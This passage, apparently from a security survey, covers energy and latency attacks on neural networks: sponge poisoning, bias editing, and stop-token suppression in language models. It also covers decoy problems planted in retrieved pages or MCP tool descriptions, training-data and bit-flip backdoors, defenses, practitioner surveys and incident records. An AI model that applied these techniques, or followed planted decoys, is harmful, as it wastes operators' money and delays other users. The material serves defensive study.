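| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 1.35× | 93.3% and 93.2% | 0.912 |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 1.46× | 76.2% and 78.1% | 0.564 |
| Faces, VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.57× | 77.1% and 79.7% | 0.555 |

The largest increase, 1.57, is close to the limit of 1 / 0.627 = 1.59, so the attack removed nearly all the savings from zero-skipping. Controlling 5% of the updates worked almost as well as controlling 15%. Accuracy improved on the face data. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a network using more of its neurons can work with smaller values and may generalize better.

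Sponge poisoning needs more access than ordinary data poisoning because the attacker has to change how the training program computes some of the updates. Someone who only contributes images can't do this, but a dishonest company that trains models for others could, as could a participant in federated learning who sends in altered updates. Cinà and colleagues leave an attack through training data alone to future work.

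### Raising the biases of a finished model

SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, edits the biases of a trained network and requires little data and no control of training. Suppose a neuron's sums follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the neuron is active on about 16% of inputs. Raising its bias by 0.5 increases this to 31%.

The attacker runs a few images through the network and records the mean and standard deviation of the sums for each bias. Starting with the first layer, the attacker raises the bias whose sums are most negative, a fraction of a standard deviation at a time, and undoes the last step if accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit or energy use has gone down. Early layers matter most because they produce the most activations.

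The table compares the attack with sponge poisoning when quality may drop by at most five points. Quality means accuracy for the classifiers and, in the last two rows, how similar the images are to those from the clean model.

| Model and data | Clean quality | SkipSponge: quality and extra energy | Sponge poisoning: quality and extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92 | 87 and 3.0% | 91 and 22.6% |
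| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 89 and 4.0% | 86 and 32.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 57 | 52 and 1.4% | 54 and 24.8% |
| VGG-16, handwritten digits | 99 | 94 and 11.8% | 97 and 8.9% |
| Autoencoder (compresses and restores images), digits | – | 95 and 13.1% | 93 and 4.4% |
| StarGAN (edits faces), changing age | – | 95 and 4.8% | 84 and 1.5% |

SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1% across the models tested. Most of the classifiers lost the full five points of accuracy, though te Lintelo and colleagues call the attack stealthy. An owner would be more likely to notice that loss than a 3% increase in energy use.

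The stealth claim has better support for image-generating models. In a comparison by 47 people, 87% of the answers were that SkipSponge's image looked closer to the clean model's than sponge poisoning's did. Part of this difference is unrelated to stealth, because SkipSponge starts from the clean model while sponge poisoning trains a new one, and even retraining without an attack would change the images somewhat.

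The attack's main advantage is that it needs few training images. With 1% of the training images, it raised the energy use of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by 4.0%. With five images, the increase was still 3.3%, and accuracy was 88% instead of 89%.

Bit flips can produce a similar effect in spiking networks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an earlier attack that uses Rowhammer to lower the thresholds at which neurons send pulses.

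### Extra energy only with a trigger

A model that always uses more energy is easier to notice, because a buyer can measure its average consumption before using it. An energy backdoor limits the increase to inputs with a trigger. Cinà and colleagues proposed the idea as future work, and researchers have since built such backdoors for image classifiers on zero-skipping chips. A suitable objective would combine the two goals:

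[loss on all examples] − λ · [E on triggered examples] + μ · [E on clean examples]

The last term keeps ordinary inputs cheap, so that the average energy of a clean test set looks normal.

This secrecy reduces the attack's effect. If triggered inputs use 1.5 times as much energy and make up 1% of all inputs, total energy use rises by only 0.5%. To do more damage, the attacker has to send many triggered inputs, which sponge poisoning was meant to avoid. The limit of 1 divided by the normal energy ratio also still applies. An energy backdoor is therefore better suited to delaying a device at a chosen moment than to increasing the victim's bill. This limit doesn't apply to language models, where a trigger can lengthen the answer.

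### Detecting and repairing sponge models

Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring how much energy or time natural inputs need and stopping any request that needs far more. This works well against inputs that need 30 times the normal amount. It doesn't help a system that needs every answer on time, such as the vision system of a self-driving car, because canceling a request leaves the system without an answer. They advise designing such systems for the worst case, with a safe fallback. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because each sponge example does more damage than an ordinary request.

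A buyer would find it hard to set a limit on a delivered model's energy ratio, because the clean networks in the table above range from 0.627 to 0.767. The buyer can't know what is normal for a task without training a clean version, and the attacker can choose λ to stay below any announced limit. Counting the active neurons in each layer gives a clearer sign of an attack. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning made more than 99% of the values positive in some layers of VGG-16, but SkipSponge changed only some layers, often by a few percentage points.

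Cinà and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by training them further with the sign of λ reversed, which rewards zero activations. The repaired face classifiers used less energy than the clean versions, and the CIFAR-10 models returned to nearly normal energy use. The VGG16 model for traffic signs still used close to the worst-case amount of energy and lost almost three points of accuracy. A good repair took about as much computation as training a new model, so a customer who outsourced the training for lack of hardware couldn't run it. A customer with enough hardware could also use the method to reduce the energy use of clean models.

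te Lintelo and colleagues tested cheaper repairs against both attacks: adding random noise to the parameters, clipping extreme values, pruning followed by retraining, and retraining with a penalty on large weights. The standard versions, which mostly change the weights of convolutional layers, had little effect on SkipSponge. Versions that deliberately lowered the biases reduced the energy use more, but in some cases they also ruined the model.

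### Simulated chips

Most of the figures for lost zeros come from a simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote and later studies reused. It counts a network's operations and memory accesses and assigns each a fixed energy, with 1,950 picojoules for fetching a 32-bit number from memory and 3.7 picojoules for a multiplication. te Lintelo and colleagues argue that the energy ratio doesn't depend on these values, which is true if they all change by the same factor. The ratio would generally be different on a chip where memory access uses less energy relative to arithmetic, because skipping a zero saves different shares of the memory energy and the arithmetic energy.

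Measurements on real hardware are scarce. Shumailov and colleagues found that sponge images raised the energy use of one small network by 1.5% on an ordinary processor, and they needed at least 100 measurements of each type of image to establish the difference. On a graphics card, the readings varied by more than 15%, which was too much to detect such a small effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, ran poisoned models on phones and reported a significant increase in energy use. They suggest that newer phone processors with built-in accelerators may be more vulnerable than older ones without them. As evidence that phone chips skip zeros, they cite Samsung's Exynos 9820, whose accelerator is 3.3 times as fast when 75% of a network's weights are zero. However, sponge poisoning targets zeros among the activations,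 not the weights, so this example doesn't show that the chip has the weakness the attack is designed to exploit.

According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, the standard software for ordinary graphics cards generally doesn't skip scattered zeros among the activations. Attacks that remove zeros therefore don't raise energy use on these cards. Early-exit attacks and inputs that turn into more tokens still do, because both add computation on any hardware.

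## Attacks that make language models and agents run too long

A language model generates text until it emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the operator's limit, so an attacker can make an answer take more compute by delaying that token.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's score by d divides its odds by e^d. Suppose the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 1/300 at every step. Answers then average 300 tokens, and only about one in a million reaches a limit of 4,096. Lowering the token's score by 4.6 divides its odds by 100. Now 87% of answers run into the limit, and the average length is about 3,800 tokens. (In real models the probability isn't constant. It is usually tiny in the middle of a sentence and high once an answer is complete.)

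Reasoning models add to the cost because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ · (L_in + L_reasoning + L_answer)

where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the prompt, the intermediate steps and the answer. The formula leaves out the growing number of look-backs in long outputs. On hard problems L_reasoning can be by far the largest of the three.

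The provider pays for the extra tokens if the customer has a flat monthly subscription. If the customer pays per token, some researchers call the attack "denial of wallet". OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, lists the problem as "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. Liu and colleagues describe this entry as covering excessive use that leads to denial of service, worse service or financial loss.

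### One extra letter in a translation

The 2020 sponge study searched from scratch for inputs that take a lot of computation. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022), a study of translation software, starts from an ordinary sentence and changes as little as one character. Its program computes which word most affects the probability of the end-of-sequence token, tries many small changes to that word, and keeps the one that gives the longest output. In one example, inserting one letter raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

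In tests of three public translation systems on 1,000 sentences each, changing one character or word raised the average processor time to between 1.9 and 32.5 times that of the original sentence, depending on the system and the type of change. On a graphics card, the range was 1.8 to 20.5 times.

The systems allowed much longer outputs than most sentences need. Of the 1,400 public translation models with a stated length limit, 1,370 set it between 500 and 600 tokens.

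*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to large language models. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports that it increased response time by an average of 325% to 3,244%. The method performed much worse in later tests on chat models. In one test, its prompts produced answers of 173 tokens, while ordinary requests produced 314.

### Prompts that suppress the stopping signal

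Those tests come from Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, who built an attack for models that simply continue a text. The attacker needs the weights. The difficulty is that gradient descent works on continuous numbers, while a prompt consists of separate tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore optimize a table of probabilities, with one row for each position in the prompt and the answer and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The program adjusts the table to minimize

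[sum of the end-of-sequence probability over all positions] + λ · [mismatch between the table and the model's own predictions]

The second term keeps the answer part of the table close to what the model would write after the prompt. At the end, the most probable tokens in the first 32 rows become the prompt.

The attack prompts raised the average output length of Samantha, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, from 314 tokens on ordinary requests to 3,952, with a limit of 4,096. The prompts are strings of unrelated tokens, but filtering out improbable text wasn't a good defense because it also blocked too many genuine requests.

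The attack is less effective at higher temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and a single chance pick can lead the model back to a normal ending. When Dong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7, Samantha's average output fell from 944 to 406 tokens under a limit of 1,024. The average for StableLM, another chat model, fell from 1,022 to 514, but adding a plain-language request for a long answer raised it to 885.

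They also ran StableLM on rented cloud servers and found that one attacker among ten users, or five among a hundred, considerably delayed everyone else. The other users' answers took no longer to compute, but their requests waited in a queue. This effect depends on how the server shares its resources. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, work on an attack called Fill and Squeeze found that long outputs alone mattered less on servers that continually regroup requests into batches. Filling the memory that stores the model's working data for all users did more harm.

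### Decoy problems and long reasoning

Reasoning models can produce very long outputs even when nobody interferes with the end-of-sequence token, because some problems take many steps. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides such problems in web pages or files that an application retrieves, so the attacker never sends a request. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model reads the planted text, works through the decoy problem and then answers the question correctly, so the user may notice only a delay.

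A decoy can work well without being hard for people. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models continue longest when a problem has many small steps that they can check and redo. To find better decoys, a language model proposes variations on the ones that have made models use the most tokens so far. Token counts vary from run to run, so the program tests each decoy several times and averages the logarithms of the counts.

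OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in 2024, normally used about 920 reasoning tokens on questions about current facts. With a decoy in the retrieved text, it used about 13,500, or 14.6 times as many, and its answers remained correct. The paper reports an increase of up to 46 times on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In coding agents, decoys in project files multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 17. One example in the paper rose from 215 to 9,693 tokens, which is 45 times as many, so the 17 is presumably an average. Kumar and colleagues quote a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 10,000 extra tokens would add $2.70 to the cost of a question.

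ReasoningBomb sends its problems directly, as short, natural-sounding prompts. Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write these prompts. They base the reward on a predicted reasoning length, because measuring the victim's real output would become slower as the attack improved. A small network makes the prediction from the internal values of an open model that has only read the prompt. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The correlation between predicted and real lengths was 0.75 for the model used in training and 0.56 for another.

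The prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens across ten models, including 2025 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. That was six to seven times as many as ordinary questions produced, which implies a baseline of roughly 3,000 tokens. The abstract also gives a ratio of 286.7, but this is the output length divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. An ordinary 20-token question with a 3,000-token response would have a ratio of 150.

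Liu and colleagues also simulated a server with a 32,000-token limit, where a tenth of the traffic was malicious. That traffic took up 64.3% of the computing time. If a tenth of the traffic means a tenth of the requests, a malicious request used, on average, about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

ReasoningBomb's prompts were not designed to be placed in retrieved text. When Kumar and colleagues put them there, o1 used only 1.12 times as many reasoning tokens as normal, which shows that the result depends on where the problem appears.

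### Agents that keep calling tools

An agent can call a model many times for one task, so an attacker can lengthen the chain of calls instead of any single answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* does this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Each tool comes with a text description of how to use it. The attacker edits only this description, using a program to search for wording that leads to more rounds of calls.

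*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports chains of more than 60,000 tokens in six language models, which raised the cost per request by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times. The agents still completed their tasks. If the largest cost increase came from a chain of about 60,000 tokens and cost is proportional to tokens, the normal request used only about 90 tokens. The increase would be a smaller multiple for an agent that already makes dozens of calls for a difficult task, because its normal token use would be much higher.

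The screening models that protect agents are also vulnerable. In an attack called From Shield to Target, planted text made these models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. One poisoned document could also delay other agents that shared the same screening model.

### The same effect from training data and flipped bits

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* calls the resource that an attack exhausts its "bottleneck" and the route it takes its "delivery channel". The bottleneck is the number of tokens whether the attack comes through a prompt, training data or a changed weight, but the channel affects how long the problem lasts. A changed weight can affect every request until someone restores the model, whereas a malicious prompt affects only one.

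Models learn when to stop from training answers that end with the end-of-sequence token. An attacker can add examples that pair a trigger with a long answer that lacks this token, so the model doesn't learn to stop after the trigger. According to the survey, a 2024 attack by Gao and colleagues poisoned under 1% of the training data and made models write endlessly on all triggered inputs. The backdoor also survived later safety training.

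Yan and colleagues' BitHydra attack needs one to four bit flips and no trigger. It treats the choice of bits as a binary optimization problem and searches for the few flips that most reduce the probability of the end-of-sequence token. A few flips can be enough because the model computes this token's score with the same weights at every step, so one bad weight can lower the score throughout the answer to any request.

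Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, target mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and skips the rest. Lin and colleagues found that some experts are active mainly when the model is about to stop. They score each expert by

τ = [share of end-of-sequence tokens for which it is active] − [share of other tokens for which it is active]

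An expert that is active for 80% of end-of-sequence tokens and 5% of others scores 0.75. For each high-scoring expert, the attack flips three bits in the router so the router picks that expert less often. To find these bits, the program records the router's inputs once and tests every candidate flip on them, which takes about 16 seconds per expert.

The abstract reports an average increase of 5,912%, but this figure comes from switching experts off in software, without bit flips. It covers 16 results from four models and four tasks, and two of those results account for 70% of the total. The median is about 2,000%.

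The bit flips themselves gave mixed results. In Mixtral-8x7B, suppressing 37 experts took 111 flips and lengthened the output by 2,500% to 5,000% on three tasks but by 48% on the fourth. Accuracy on the two classification tasks stayed at 80% or higher. Suppressing two experts took six flips and lengthened the output by 1% to 202%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the largest increases, up to 87,300%. In that test, however, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 2%, which an owner would notice. Lin and colleagues didn't flip any bits in real memory.

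### How the operator's limit sets the ceiling

An attack can't make an answer longer than the operator allows, so the largest possible factor is

limit / normal length

With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a normal answer of 300, an attack can lengthen the answer by a factor of at most 4,096 / 300 ≈ 13.7. A weaker attack could reach a larger factor on a server with a higher limit. The table applies the formula to Samantha under the attack by Dong and colleagues and to Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model, with 16 experts suppressed.

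| Model | Limit | Normal length | Length under attack | Increase | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6× | 13.1× |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, film reviews | 512 | 50 | 383 | 7.7× | 10.2× |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, film reviews | 2,048 | 50 | 1,443 | 28.9× | 41.0× |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, film reviews | 4,096 | 50 | 2,880 | 57.6× | 82.0× |

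(The lengths for Samantha appear to include the 32-token prompt.) In the Phi-3.5-MoE tests, 31% of the answers ended by themselves before reaching the length limit, whichever of the three limits was set, so the attack succeeded equally often at each. The increase rose from 7.7 to 57.6 times because the operator allowed longer answers.

Very short normal answers also inflate the factor. The 87,300% increase for DeepSeek-V2-Lite means an output 874 times the normal length. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, this is possible only if the normal answer is little more than one token long. An attack that extends a 300-token answer to 1,024 tokens produces about as much output, but its factor is only 3.4.

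The most tokens an agent can generate is the number of calls it is allowed times the token limit per call. In a test on ten small programming tasks, Lin and colleagues allowed an agent about nine rounds of planning with 2,048 tokens each, or 18,432 in total. The agent normally used about 2,200 tokens on planning, but it used about 13,100 with the stopping-related experts switched off by hand.

The next table lists the baseline for each attack.

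| Attack | Baseline | Quantity | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMTSloth | The same sentence without the change | Processor time | 1.9 to 32.5×, averages |
| Engorgio, on Samantha | Other, ordinary requests | Tokens | 12.6×, average |
| OverThink, on o1 | The same questions with clean text | Reasoning tokens | 14.6×, average |
| ReasoningBomb | Ordinary questions | Tokens | 6 to 7×, average |
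| Beyond Max Tokens | Normal agent requests | Cost per request | 658×, maximum |
| Groundhog, 111 flips in Mixtral-8x7B | The same requests with an unaltered router | Tokens | 1.5 to 51×, averages by task |

These factors don't rank the attacks, because an attack with a smaller factor can add more tokens. ReasoningBomb has the smallest factor among the prompt-based attacks, but it adds nearly 16,000 tokens to a baseline of about 3,000, while the attack on Samantha adds about 3,600. Cost and time don't rise in proportion to tokens, because they also depend on prices, hardware and other users' requests.

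### Where a limit has to sit

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* distinguishes admission caps, which limit the work that enters a computationally heavy stage, from emission caps, which limit the results that leave it. For example, object detectors compare candidate boxes to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair of 10,000 boxes takes about 50 million comparisons, and an emission cap that then keeps the best 300 boxes does not reduce that number. An admission cap of 1,000 boxes would reduce it to about 500,000.

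The best evidence for admission caps so far comes from software that tracks objects across video frames. Under an attack that flooded the software with false objects, the tracking stage took 140 milliseconds per frame. Capping how many objects could enter each matching step reduced this to 12.6 milliseconds.

Limiting a language model's output tokens also limits the computation spent generating them, because each token takes one step. The limit doesn't cover the computation needed to read a long prompt, however, and in an agent it usually resets with each call. An attacker can therefore keep every answer below the limit and still make the agent use a lot of computation in total. Containing an attack like Beyond Max Tokens requires a limit for the whole task that counts all calls, including those to screening models.

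Only a limit that the software enforces is certain to hold. Developers can instruct a model to be brief, but it may not comply, and an attacker may be able to remove the instruction. Developers can also train a model to reason more concisely. One such method shortened the reasoning on school arithmetic problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but it does not guarantee a maximum length.

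### What limits cost legitimate users

Attackers can adapt their requests until a detector misclassifies them as harmless. ReasoningBomb passed a combined check of prompts and outputs 98.4% of the time, though better detectors than those tested may be possible. A limit applies whether or not a request looks malicious, so disguising the request doesn't help an attacker exceed it. However, it also restricts legitimate users who need more than it allows.

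Chen and colleagues argue that low limits on output length are impractical for translation. In a collection of United Nations documents, a limit of 42 tokens would cut off half of the Russian translations from Chinese, but the longest translation was 180 tokens. If those lengths use the same units as the software's limit, a limit of 200 would have cut off none of them and allowed an attacker less than half as much output as the common limit of 512.

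Choosing a limit is harder for reasoning models because nobody knows how difficult the next question will be. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may return an incomplete answer or none, and the customer may still have to pay for the tokens. Limits that adjust to apparent difficulty would cut off fewer genuine problems, but a decoy that looks difficult could then raise the limit.

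Shared limits can also block legitimate users. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes a test of a system in which small devices send images they are uncertain about to a larger cloud model. During a flood of requests from fake accounts, a shared limit on requests from unauthenticated users cut the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, compared with 2.8% without the limit.

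## How realistic the attacks are in practice

Researchers usually test these attacks on systems they set up themselves, so they can give the attacker whatever access the attack needs. A real attacker has to get that access from someone else.

### What companies leave open

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI systems what outsiders can access. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees and more than a quarter at companies with over 1,000.

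| Part of the system | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| Model weights | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Queries to the model | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| The model's outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

(The remaining participants gave another answer or none.)

An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data needs access twice, first to alter the data and later to submit the trigger. Only 4.7% of participants allowed both kinds of access. But an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it, and at least 42% of the participants whose training data were closed took some of the data from public sources.

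Downloaded models are a more common entry point. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties. These participants depend on their suppliers' honesty and security, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them an arbitrary attacker could reach.

### Where the papers assume more

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with an existing review of 32 backdoor papers. In 20 of them, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. In practice, companies tended to take either a large share of their data or none of it from public sources. At most 10.7% of participants fell into the range most common in the papers.

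The real gap is probably wider, because a company that takes 60% of its data from the web doesn't get all of that data from one attacker. This is a weakness of the papers' experiments more than a reason to doubt that backdoors are practical, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in the study by Souly and colleagues.

Query limits are a bigger obstacle for some sponge attacks. The search for computationally demanding inputs to Microsoft's translation service took around 200,000 queries. Only about 17% of the survey's participants allowed more than 100,000 queries, while 36.5% allowed none and 15.6% allowed fewer than 100. An attacker who hides a decoy problem in a web page doesn't need to query the victim's system, but the system has to read the page.

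The survey also covered two conditions that other attacks depend on. Of the participants, 88.8% used open-source code in development, so a tampered library could in principle rearrange their initial weights or reorder their data. The attacker would first have to get that library onto the victim's machine, and the survey didn't measure how hard that is. Energy-saving methods were used regularly by 34.3% of participants and occasionally by another 24%. However, the question covered energy-saving software of any kind, and some methods, such as using a smaller number format, save energy without skipping zeros, so an attack on activation sparsity could probably affect a smaller share of systems.

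All these answers are self-reported, and participants could describe only the access they knew about. The survey is from mid-2023, and the team didn't recruit people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. It provides little evidence about today's agents, which read web pages and documents that outsiders can write.

### Whole workflows instead of single models

Most papers attack one model in isolation. But when Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, eleven described their project as a sequence of steps, and six said it contained several models or pipelines. In such a system, a wrong answer from one model may cause errors in the next, or a later check may catch it. An attack success rate measured on a single model doesn't show which will happen.

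Most participants had heard of poisoning, evasion, model stealing and membership inference, but only one reported being "familiar" with any attack, which the questionnaire defined as being able to write down the mathematics. Adversarial initialization was largely unknown, as the researchers had expected. The term "neural trojans", which means something close to backdoors, was also largely unknown. This suggests that some of the unfamiliarity was with academic vocabulary.

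Five of the 15 participants didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked. Seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four considered the problem someone else's responsibility. One participant took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module. The researchers meant a backdoor in a neural network, but the participant's reading is closer to most actual supply-chain attacks.

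### Access, cost and repair compared

| | Backdoor | Weight perturbation | Adversarial initialization | Sponge attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Training data or the model before delivery, plus a way to submit the trigger | The model's file or memory, usually with knowledge of the weights | Code that sets the initial weights | Queries or text the model reads; for sponge poisoning, the training process |
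| Attacker's cost | As few as 75 images or 250 documents in tests | Often under 20 bit flips in simulation, but days of preparation on a card with ECC | One sorting step, without any data | One prompt, once the attacker has found one that works |
| Persistence | In every copy of the model, sometimes even after fine-tuning | Until a reload for flips in memory; until someone replaces an altered file | Through training and into the finished model | One request for an input; every request for a poisoned model |
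| Visibility | Ordinary tests miss it | Accuracy often falls; a full checksum detects the change | Looks like a hard task or bad luck; row averages reveal it | Answers usually stay correct, but time or energy rises |
| Repair | Hard to confirm without new training on trusted data | Reload a verified copy | Redraw the weights and train again | Limit the work per task; repair or replace a poisoned model |

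Sponge prompts need the least access but are the easiest to contain. Backdoors need only modest access and are hard to repair, which makes them the most worrying of the four attacks for anyone who relies on outside data or models.

### How NIST and MITRE classify them

Two public catalogs are meant to give defenders a common vocabulary. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by what they harm. *ATLAS* (2026), from the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, lists the techniques that attackers use or could use against AI systems.

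ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique, using three levels (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "Demonstrated" ones have worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" ones have been used in real attacks.

| Attack | NIST, March 2025 | ATLAS, July 2026 | Evidence level in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning, an integrity violation | Training Data Poisoning, or Poison AI Model | Realized, or Demonstrated |
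| Weight perturbation | Model poisoning, under integrity, availability and supply chain | Poison AI Model | Demonstrated |
| Adversarial initialization | No class of its own; closest to supply-chain model poisoning | Fits Poison AI Model, which includes interference with training | Demonstrated, for the technique as a whole |
| Sponge attack | Energy-latency attack, an availability violation | Cost Harvesting, or Denial of AI Service | Feasible, or Demonstrated |

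These categories are broader than the four attacks, so a category's rating may not hold for each attack within it. Training Data Poisoning is rated "Realized", but it covers any harmful change to training data, with or without a trigger. Poison AI Model covers direct changes to weights, but its rating doesn't mean that every way of changing them has been demonstrated. NIST's index also has no separate class for bit flips.

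The attack in the NIST taxonomy most similar to adversarial initialization targets dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons. By manipulating that randomness, an attacker can make the model worse at recognizing chosen classes. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack as supply-chain model poisoning.

Sponge attacks are hard to classify in both catalogs. NIST's index lists energy-latency attacks only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, although the largest effects occur in language models. For generative AI, a prompt that wastes computation would have to go under prompt injection. Since June 2025, NIST's page for the taxonomy has noted an unspecified error in this part of the index. ATLAS lists sponge examples under Cost Harvesting, which it rates "Feasible", but its description of Denial of AI Service, rated "Demonstrated", also includes inputs that require heavy,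 useless computation. The "Feasible" rating seems too low, since the test on Microsoft's translation service demonstrated the attack on a deployed system.

### Real incidents

Vassilev and colleagues list three cases in which attackers poisoned training data in practice. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave, and the company took it down within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's filter counted as spam. In the third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one type of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would misclassify it.

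All three systems kept learning from what users sent, so the attackers didn't have to break in. None of the three accounts describes a hidden trigger, so these are cases of data poisoning but not of backdoors in the sense of BadNets. The anti-AI tools whose output has reached public text collections also poison data without planting a backdoor, and so far none has been proven to damage a model.

Companies also see attacks that never become public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, 24 of whom said someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described an attack specific to machine learning, and two of those were poisoning. In the clearer case, employees labeling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The other descriptions were of data breaches and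 ordinary attacks, or too vague to classify.

Malicious code in model files is a different threat from a backdoor in the weights, although people often call both backdoors. Some file formats can run code when a user loads the model, and ATLAS rates malware hidden in this way as "Realized". In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public model collection. Such code can give an attacker control of the computer even if the model's weights are sound. A format that stores only numbers prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a backdoor in the weights. ATLAS also cites the December 2022 compromise of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used training library, which was caused by ordinary malware in a package that PyTorch depended on.

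Abuse of computing power is common, but the known cases are mostly theft. Two participants in the 2022 survey reported stolen resources, one of them to cryptocurrency miners. MITRE distinguishes such hijacking, where attackers want the computing power for themselves, from cost harvesting, where they want to raise the victim's costs by wasting it. A thief has no reason to use a sponge example, since it would use up the computing power they want to steal.

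The closest known event to an attack on initial weights happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It didn't mention initial weights, but the case shows that someone with access to a training system may well sabotage it.

There appear to be no publicly recorded real-world cases of three of the four attack classes: bit flips or other direct edits to the weights of a model in use, rearranged initial weights, and sponge attacks meant to waste a victim's energy or money. For backdoors, real data poisoning has been recorded, but there is apparently no confirmed case of an outsider planting a hidden trigger in a deployed model. The GPU attacks and Eclypsium's altered chatbot were demonstrations by researchers.

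### What the missing record means

One explanation is that the attacks aren't worth the trouble. Most companies keep their weights and training data closed, and anyone who gets in can steal data or install malware with standard tools. Several participants in the 2022 survey gave similar reasons for not worrying about poisoning. They said in fourteen answers that outsiders couldn't reach the data, and in eight that they doubted anyone would want to attack.

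The other explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks or don't report them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models. That finding is six years old, and tools have improved since. But even an alert team can struggle to tell an attack from a fault. One participant in the 2022 survey described a model that got worse after a badly configured filter let a single family of malware flood its training data, which looked like poisoning. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how easily participants would detect an attack, but had to discard the answers as uninformative. Companies may also prefer to keep quiet. After internal risk assessments, two multinational firms refused to be interviewed by Bieringer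 and colleagues.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if attacks are easy to notice. Suppose victims have a 1% chance of noticing and publicly reporting each attack, independently of the others. There would then be a 37% chance that 100 attacks produced no public reports. If the chance of reporting each attack were 50%, there would be only a 3% chance that five attacks all went unreported.

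Large sponge attacks raise bills and response times, so the lack of reports is fair evidence that they are rare, although a victim could mistake one for heavy traffic. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that backdoors and adversarial initialization are rare, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and the effects of adversarial initialization look like those of a difficult task. For bit flips, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, because a ruined model is hard to miss, but restarting it usually fixes the problem and erases the traces of the attack.
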